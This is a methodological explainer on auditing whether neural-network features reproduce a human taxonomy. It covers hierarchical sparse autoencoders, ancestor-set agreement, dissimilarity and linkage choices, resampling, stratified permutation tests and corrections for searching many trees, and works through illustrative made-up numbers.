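Tree SAE arranges its features in two or four layers and assigns each one a parent in an earlier layer. A gate sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. Training penalizes the error after each layer as well as at the end:

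‖x̂₁ − x‖² + ‖x̂₁ + x̂₂ − x‖² + …

The parents therefore have to account for much of the input before the children add detail. Training also moves children that have stopped firing to parents where they would be more useful.

Cao and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 24,000 features on GPT-2 small, an older language model. Tree SAE had less absorption than the standard version and about as much as the Matryoshka design, the family that includes ActMSAE and ArchMSAE. In the main test, a pair passed if both decoder vectors were among the five closest to d\*. Tree SAE had substantially more passing pairs than any other design, though some of its pairs still failed and its training favors the property this test measures. Cao and colleagues also report that its rigid structure leaves more features permanently inactive than other designs do.

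### Weaker evidence from an imposed hierarchy

Tree SAE's gate guarantees a perfect implication score, even if the program assigns parents at random. Tree SAE and H-SAE both give each child a single parent, so a spoon would have to be either cutlery or a container, not both. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) learns features and the links between them at the same time, and uses a training penalty to strengthen the alignment between parent and child. In all three cases, part of the hierarchy comes from the method, so agreement with a human taxonomy is weaker evidence about the network.

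Agreement with a human taxonomy is stronger evidence when the autoencoder treats its features as independent. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted autoencoders to the layers of DINOv2 and found that features in the later layers reflected ImageNet's taxonomy. If the autoencoder's design imposes a hierarchy, an auditor can get a baseline by training the same design on an untrained network's activations. An auditor can also hold out categories. *HiPACE* (2026), which studies absorption, fixes its statistic on one set of word families before scoring WordNet families it hasn't used.

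### Comparing it with a human taxonomy

Before an auditor can calculate any distance, features have to be matched with named concepts. For a concept with labeled inputs, precision is the share of a feature's active inputs that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs on which the feature is active. The best match is the feature with the highest

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

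With 6,144 features, some will match a concept by chance, so the auditor should choose matches using one set of inputs and check them on another. Each feature should match only one concept.

The auditor then removes unmatched leaves from both hierarchies. If the reference has 100 concepts and only 60 have a matching feature, the score covers only those 60, so the auditor should report the number of matches with it. The auditor can skip unmatched features between a leaf and a named ancestor, because they only add detail.

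Features with several parents are the remaining difficulty. Suppose the reference puts a tennis racket, a tennis court and a tennis ball under "tennis", and the tennis ball, a basketball and a soccer ball under "ball". The tennis ball belongs to both categories, so no tree can contain both groups. Cutting one of its parent links would produce a tree, but the auditor might cut the link to "tennis" in the reference and the link to "ball" in the network's hierarchy. The two trees would then have no groups in common, and their Robinson-Foulds distance would be at its maximum, even if the original hierarchies were identical.

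Comparing sets of ancestors avoids the cut. If A(x) is the set of named ancestors of leaf x in the reference and B(x) is the set in the network's hierarchy, the agreement for that leaf is

J(x) = |A(x) ∩ B(x)| / |A(x) ∪ B(x)|

The auditor averages this over all the leaves. The auditor could use the same method to score an autoencoder that learns a graph instead of a tree, as in *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026).

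### How one absorbed feature changes a clade

If the racket feature absorbs tennis, and the tennis feature is active on only 85 percent of the racket feature's inputs, the 90 percent rule no longer links the two features.

| Leaf | Reference ancestors | Network ancestors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Tennis | None | 0 |
| Tennis court | Tennis | Tennis | 1 |
| Tennis ball | Tennis, ball | Tennis, ball | 1 |
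| Basketball | Ball | Ball | 1 |
| Soccer ball | Ball | Ball | 1 |

The average agreement is 0.8. A clade test would fail "tennis" completely, because the group now contains only the court and the ball. Its purity is still 100 percent, but its completeness has fallen to 67 percent. Comparing ancestor sets confines the error to the racket, provided the auditor identifies "tennis" by its matching feature. If the auditor identified it by the leaves below it, the court and the ball would also lose an ancestor, and the average would drop to 0.47.

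The threshold matters as much as the measure. Had the rate been 92 percent, the link would have survived and the clade would have passed. Grandien and colleagues kept any feature active on at least 20 images, so rare features add sampling error. With 20 independent images and a true rate of 85 percent, the observed rate would reach 90 percent about 40 percent of the time, leaving aside the weighting by activation. Redrawing the images and counting how often each link appears would reveal such cases.

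A link may also be missing only because the autoencoder failed to capture it. In the earlier example, the activation vector for a racket is t + r, whether or not the tennis feature fires. If a court's vector is t + c, with c perpendicular to both t and r, the racket and court vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a tree of concept vectors could still place them together. Before reporting that the network has separated rackets from tennis, an auditor can train a linear classifier to detect tennis from the original activations, using no racket photographs. If the classifier also labels rackets as tennis, the link is present in the network's activations and the autoencoder has lost it.

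## A worked audit on a small set of concepts

The example below uses made-up numbers, not data from a real network. It has four concepts, few enough to work through by hand, and two numbers per concept.

| Concept | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (10, 2) | 10.20 |
| Okapi | (2, 0.4) | 2.04 |
| Car | (2, 12) | 12.17 |
| Landau | (0.4, 2.4) | 2.43 |

An okapi is a relative of the giraffe, and a landau is a horse-drawn carriage. The intended clades are dog with okapi and car with landau. The first number in each vector is higher for animals, and the second is higher for vehicles. The vectors for the rare words, okapi and landau, are a fifth as long as those for the common words, dog and car.

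Cosine distance recovers both. Okapi's vector is dog's divided by five, so the distance between them is 0, and the same goes for car and landau. Every pair of one animal and one vehicle has a distance of

1 − (10 × 2 + 2 × 12) / (10.20 × 12.17) = 0.65

Average linkage therefore merges the two intended pairs at 0 and joins them at 0.65. Euclidean distance gives a different table.

| | Okapi | Car | Landau |
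|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 8.16 | 12.81 | 9.61 |
| **Okapi** | | 11.60 | 2.56 |
| **Car** | | | 9.73 |

Okapi and landau merge first, at 2.56. Their average distance is 8.88 to dog and 10.67 to car, so dog joins them at 8.88. Car joins last, at (12.81 + 11.60 + 9.73) / 3 = 11.38. This tree has the clades {okapi, landau} and {dog, okapi, landau}, and neither is intended. The Robinson-Foulds distance is

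2 + 2 − 2 × 0 = 4

which is the maximum for four leaves. The vectors separate animals from vehicles perfectly, so this is a false alarm. Changing the linkage doesn't help, because single, complete and Ward linkage all give the same branching with these distances.

### Full support for the wrong pair

Suppose each number in the vectors has a sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.2, about a tenth of okapi's length. To break up the wrong pair, the error would have to bring okapi closer to dog than to landau. The gap between those two distances is 8.16 − 2.56 = 5.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Reversing it would take an error of more than 12 standard deviations, so the wrong pair would appear in practically every rebuilt tree.

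The intended pairs do just as well under cosine distance. Okapi would have to move by 1.16, nearly six standard deviations, before it pointed closer to car than to dog. Resampling therefore gives both trees almost full support, as it did for the two yeast trees, since it measures sampling error and not bias.

### Step 1: Fix the concepts and intended clades

An auditor should write down the concepts, the intended clades and the rules for dropping a concept before building any tree. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measures how much the choice of categories can matter. It tests how well the dissimilarities between vowels in speech models match the vowels' acoustic distances, which phoneticians can measure independently. Trained models beat simpler descriptions of the sound by an average of 0.0545 on a correlation scale. But if two analysts each picked five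 English vowel categories at random, their estimates of that advantage would differ by 0.146 on average. The number of categories made no measurable difference.

Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 broader ones also helped weak models more than strong ones, raising the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A concept audit could similarly favor weak models if its only intended clades are broad, such as animals and vehicles.

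Rules for dropping data need the same care. Discarding short vowel recordings changed the gap for Polish from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that they could estimate such effects from which vowels the rule removed, but the correlation was only 0.12. An auditor who drops concepts with too few prompts should therefore try several cutoffs.

Each category should include both common and rare words, as the four-concept example does, so that frequency alone can't separate the categories.

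### Step 2: Choose dissimilarities for stated reasons

*Measuring the Measures* (2025), which evaluates ways to compare networks, recommends choosing a measure by its purpose instead of its popularity. The paper is about whole networks, but the advice also applies to concept vectors. Here, the choice depends mainly on whether a vector's length is a nuisance or part of the concept's meaning.

In the example, vector length reflects word frequency, which is unrelated to the taxonomy. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) describes this problem in vectors made from word counts, where a frequent word has a longer vector than a rare synonym. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, found a weaker effect in BERT, an older language model. They averaged each word's vectors over all its contexts and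 compared the length of the average with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The correlation was 0.375 when they excluded function words such as "the", so frequency accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in length.

Cosine distance ignores vector length, but word frequency can still affect it. In the same study, the cosine similarity between two uses of a word in the same sense tended to be lower for more frequent words, with a correlation of −0.30. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues attribute this to the longer vectors of frequent words. Since length alone can't change cosine similarity, the vectors' directions must also vary more, perhaps because people use common words in more varied contexts. Still, the researchers' correction for frequency, fitted to human judgments, weakened the correlation to −0.14.

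*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports that words of similar frequency have a higher cosine similarity than their meanings justify, a bias that could directly produce the wrong pair. If each vector in the example is given a third number, 4 for the rare words and 0 for the common ones, the cosine distance between okapi and landau is 0.16, compared with 0.55 between okapi and dog and 0.48 between landau and car. Cosine distance then wrongly pairs okapi with landau, as Euclidean distance did.

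In other cases, length carries information that an audit needs. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes a model in which a vector's length represents how general a word is and its angle represents what the word is similar to. Cosine distance would discard the information about hierarchy levels. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar loss in a study that doesn't involve concepts. In reasoning models, the size of the changes in activations between tokens and layers helped predict whether an answer was correct, and cosine similarity lost most of that signal. In some other models, cosine similarity did as well or better.

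The right choice for a model's output layer is less clear. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) argues that cosine similarity suits this layer because the score for a token is

‖h‖ × ‖w‖ × cos θ

where h is the vector for the text so far, w is the token's vector and θ is the angle between them. But the formula includes the length of w. If two token vectors point the same way and one is twice as long, their cosine distance is 0, yet one token's score is always double the other's. The model doesn't treat those tokens as interchangeable.

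Cosine distance is therefore not automatically the right choice. An auditor can check how strongly vector length correlates with word frequency, and can add synonyms that differ in frequency, such as "car" and "automobile", as a control. A dissimilarity that puts "automobile" closer to "okapi" than to "car" is a poor measure of meaning.

### Step 3: Build trees under several dissimilarities and linkages

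The next table adds three dissimilarities to the example, all with average linkage. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of two vectors.

| Dissimilarity | Pairs at the bottom of the tree | Intended clades recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Dog–okapi, car–landau | 2 of 2 |
| Euclidean, with every vector scaled to length 1 | Dog–okapi, car–landau | 2 of 2 |
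| Euclidean | Okapi–landau | 0 of 2 |
| Manhattan | Okapi–landau | 0 of 2 |
| Cosine, after subtracting the mean vector | Okapi–landau | 0 of 2 |

The last row shows that "cosine distance" doesn't fully describe a method, because many researchers subtract the mean first, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors. The mean here is (3.6, 4.2), so okapi becomes (−1.6, −3.8) and landau becomes (−3.2, −1.8). Both now point away from the common words, and their cosine distance is only 0.21. Scaling the vectors to length 1 before subtracting the mean avoids the problem.

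Three of the five dissimilarities give the wrong tree, so a majority vote would choose it. Euclidean and Manhattan distance are both sensitive to length, so they tend to produce the same error. The two dissimilarities that give the right tree aren't independent either, because they always rank pairs in the same order. Agreement between dissimilarities is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed.

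Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) measured this kind of agreement in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The leaves of their trees are 12 methods for tracing a language model's output back to its training documents. They computed the similarity between the methods in six ways, built trees from each by average linkage, and compared the trees by cophenetic correlation.

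Trees from different measures of the same quantity, such as two ways of comparing the methods' rankings of documents, had average correlations of about 0.57 to 0.70, compared with only 0.02 to 0.30 for trees from measures of different quantities. Each measure gave fairly consistent trees across models and tasks, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.80, so a tree can be stable under one measure and look quite different under another. An auditor should group dissimilarity measures by what they capture, such as direction alone or direction and length, and compare trees between groups as well as within them.

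Easy distinctions can also inflate agreement. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked 27 representations by three measures, and the rankings correlated at 0.94 or higher. When they left out the untrained networks and other controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. Similarly, two concept trees may both separate animals from vehicles but group mammals and birds differently.

### Step 4: Resample and run null models

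The auditor then rebuilds each tree from resampled prompts, keeping related prompts together and using the same resamples for every dissimilarity measure. Next, the auditor runs null models, including groups of unrelated words. Ordinary label shuffling must be refined when a nuisance variable such as word frequency could explain the match.

Suppose an audit has six common animals and six rare vehicles, and the network's vectors reflect only frequency. The tree still separates the animals from the vehicles. Of the 924 ways to divide the twelve names between the tree's two groups of six, only two match the taxonomy. An ordinary shuffle of the names therefore gives a p-value of 0.002, which makes the match look convincing even though it comes only from frequency.

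A stratified permutation shuffles names only among words of similar frequency. Here, animals trade places with animals and vehicles with vehicles, so every shuffled tree matches as well as the real one and the p-value is 1. The test correctly shows that this list can't separate meaning from frequency. With three common and three rare words in each category, there would be 20 × 20 = 400 divisions, two of which would match, so a perfect tree would get a p-value of 0.005. In the four-concept example, half of the stratified shuffles match, so even the correct tree can't be statistically significant.

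In *Taxonomy-aware distances between scholarly topic profiles via an exact simplex embedding*, Gubanov and Chkhartishvili (August 2026) used a stratified permutation to test whether vectors made from short texts about 4,516 research topics reflect the taxonomy of OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. For each topic, they drew pairs of other topics, one nearer in the taxonomy and one farther away, and checked which had the smaller cosine distance. The nearer topic had the smaller distance 69 percent of the time at the two lower levels of the taxonomy and 70 percent at the highest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

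Texts of similar length might have similar vectors whatever their subject, so the researchers sorted the topics into ten groups by text length and shuffled the vectors only within each group. None of 1,999 shuffles did as well as the real vectors at their weakest level, which gives a p-value of 0.0005. The researchers also resampled the topics used as starting points 1,000 times and found a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

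These are good checks for chance and text length, but the match is modest, since the farther topic won about three comparisons in ten. OpenAlex supplied both the taxonomy and the texts, so they aren't independent. When the researchers made the vectors with a different network, the estimated heights of the taxonomy's branching points had a rank correlation of only 0.79 with the original ones, a difference that resampling topics couldn't have revealed.

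### Step 5: Give each intended clade a verdict

Each intended clade gets one of three verdicts for each combination of dissimilarity and linkage. Two groups conflict if they overlap but neither contains the other.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | The intended clade has high support |
| Contradicted | A clade that conflicts with it has high support |
| Unresolved | Neither has high support |

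Biologists use similar rules. *DiscoVista* (Sayyari, Whitfield and Mirarab, 2017) introduced software that checks groups chosen in advance against many trees. The software marks a group as strongly rejected if the group conflicts with a well-supported branch, and weakly rejected if the conflict disappears once poorly supported branches are removed. In an audit, a weak rejection would count as unresolved.

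The auditor has to set the threshold for high support beforehand. *Characterizing gene tree conflict in plastome-inferred phylogenies* treats any branch with less than 70 percent support as uninformative. Felsenstein's 95 percent is stricter and leaves more clades unresolved. With any threshold above 50 percent, the same set of trees can't both support and contradict a clade.

In the example, cosine distance supports both intended clades. Euclidean distance contradicts both, because {okapi, landau} has almost full support and shares one member with each intended clade. The clade {dog, okapi, landau} doesn't conflict with {dog, okapi}, because it contains the whole pair. If noisier data gave {dog, okapi} 60 percent support and {okapi, landau} 35 percent, the intended clade would be unresolved at either threshold.

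A single concept can change the verdict for a large category. If 19 of 20 animals stay together but "bat" always joins the sports equipment, the verdict for animals is "contradicted". The auditor should therefore name the concepts responsible. A behavioral check can then test whether the model also extends facts about sports equipment to bats.

### Picking the best of 600 trees

Five dissimilarities, four linkages and 30 layers give 600 trees. Someone can search them for a tree that matches the taxonomy or one that doesn't, depending on whether they want the network to pass. Schoenegger and Roth warn of the same danger in their field, where people could choose an attribution method to suit the claim they want to make.

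The search can mislead an honest auditor too. The chance that a random balanced tree of eight concepts matches a planted taxonomy is 1 in 315. Among 600 independent trees, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (314/315)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.85

Real trees from neighboring layers are similar, so 600 trees amount to fewer than 600 independent attempts. But even 20 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 if there were no effect.

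*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The analysis found apparent responses because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper produces a similar result in a language model with random weights. Some of the many combinations of layer and activation direction correlated at p < 0.05 with whether a movie review was positive.

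Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how to correct for choosing the best layer. Each time they shuffle the data, they repeat the whole search and keep the best score. They then calculate the p-value from these best scores as in ordinary label shuffling.

For a concept audit, each shuffle would apply the same relabeling to all 600 trees. The auditor would then compare the best tree under the real labels with the best tree under each shuffle. If the auditor shuffles labels within frequency groups, this comparison corrects for both the search and frequency.

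In tests on random data, Gröger and colleagues found that the uncorrected best score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. The best score was still inflated when they corrected each layer comparison separately and then took the highest. Correcting for the whole search removed the inflation.

Choosing the best layer can also favor deep networks over simple baselines, which have only one layer. In Khaous and Wisniewski's data, this advantage accounted for 46 percent of the reported margin. A simpler safeguard is to choose the layer, dissimilarity and linkage using one set of categories, then test that choice on a separate set.

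### Reporting the range

An auditor can report how the result varies instead of choosing one tree. Social scientists do this in a multiverse analysis, repeating a study under many reasonable choices. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a related method, extreme bounds analysis, which looks for the smallest and largest estimates. In the example, the number of intended clades recovered ranges from zero to two across the five dissimilarities.

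Such a range is useful only if the choices behind it are defensible. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses whose assumptions someone is prepared to defend. In one of its three cases, following this rule reversed the conclusion that a finding was fragile.

The auditor can also report the clades that appear under every defensible choice. *Molecular phylogeny of pearl oysters and their relatives (Mollusca, Bivalvia, Pterioidea)* does this for 22 ways of lining up DNA sequences, giving one tree with the groups found under all 22 and another with those found under most. In the four-concept example, no clade appears under all five dissimilarities, and the majority tree is wrong. If the auditor has good evidence that length reflects only frequency, they can exclude the three dissimilarities that depend on length, including cosine distance after subtracting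 the mean. Both intended clades appear under the remaining two, but those two were certain to agree, so the result depends on the evidence about length.

A small grid can show the same information for each clade. *Induction of apoptosis by double-stranded RNA* prints a grid below each branching point of a protein tree, with a gray square for each analysis that recovers the clade and an X for each that doesn't. In an audit, the grid could show the three verdicts, with a row for each dissimilarity measure and a column for each linkage method.

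The overall verdict can follow a rule that *Making Mosquito Taxonomy Useful* applies to naming biological groups. As many independent datasets and methods as possible should support a named group, and none should strongly contradict it unless there is a biological explanation. In a concept audit, a contradiction might instead be explained by a dissimilarity that measures word frequency. The auditor should still publish the tree from that dissimilarity and the evidence against it, because someone who thinks length carries meaning would reach a different verdict.
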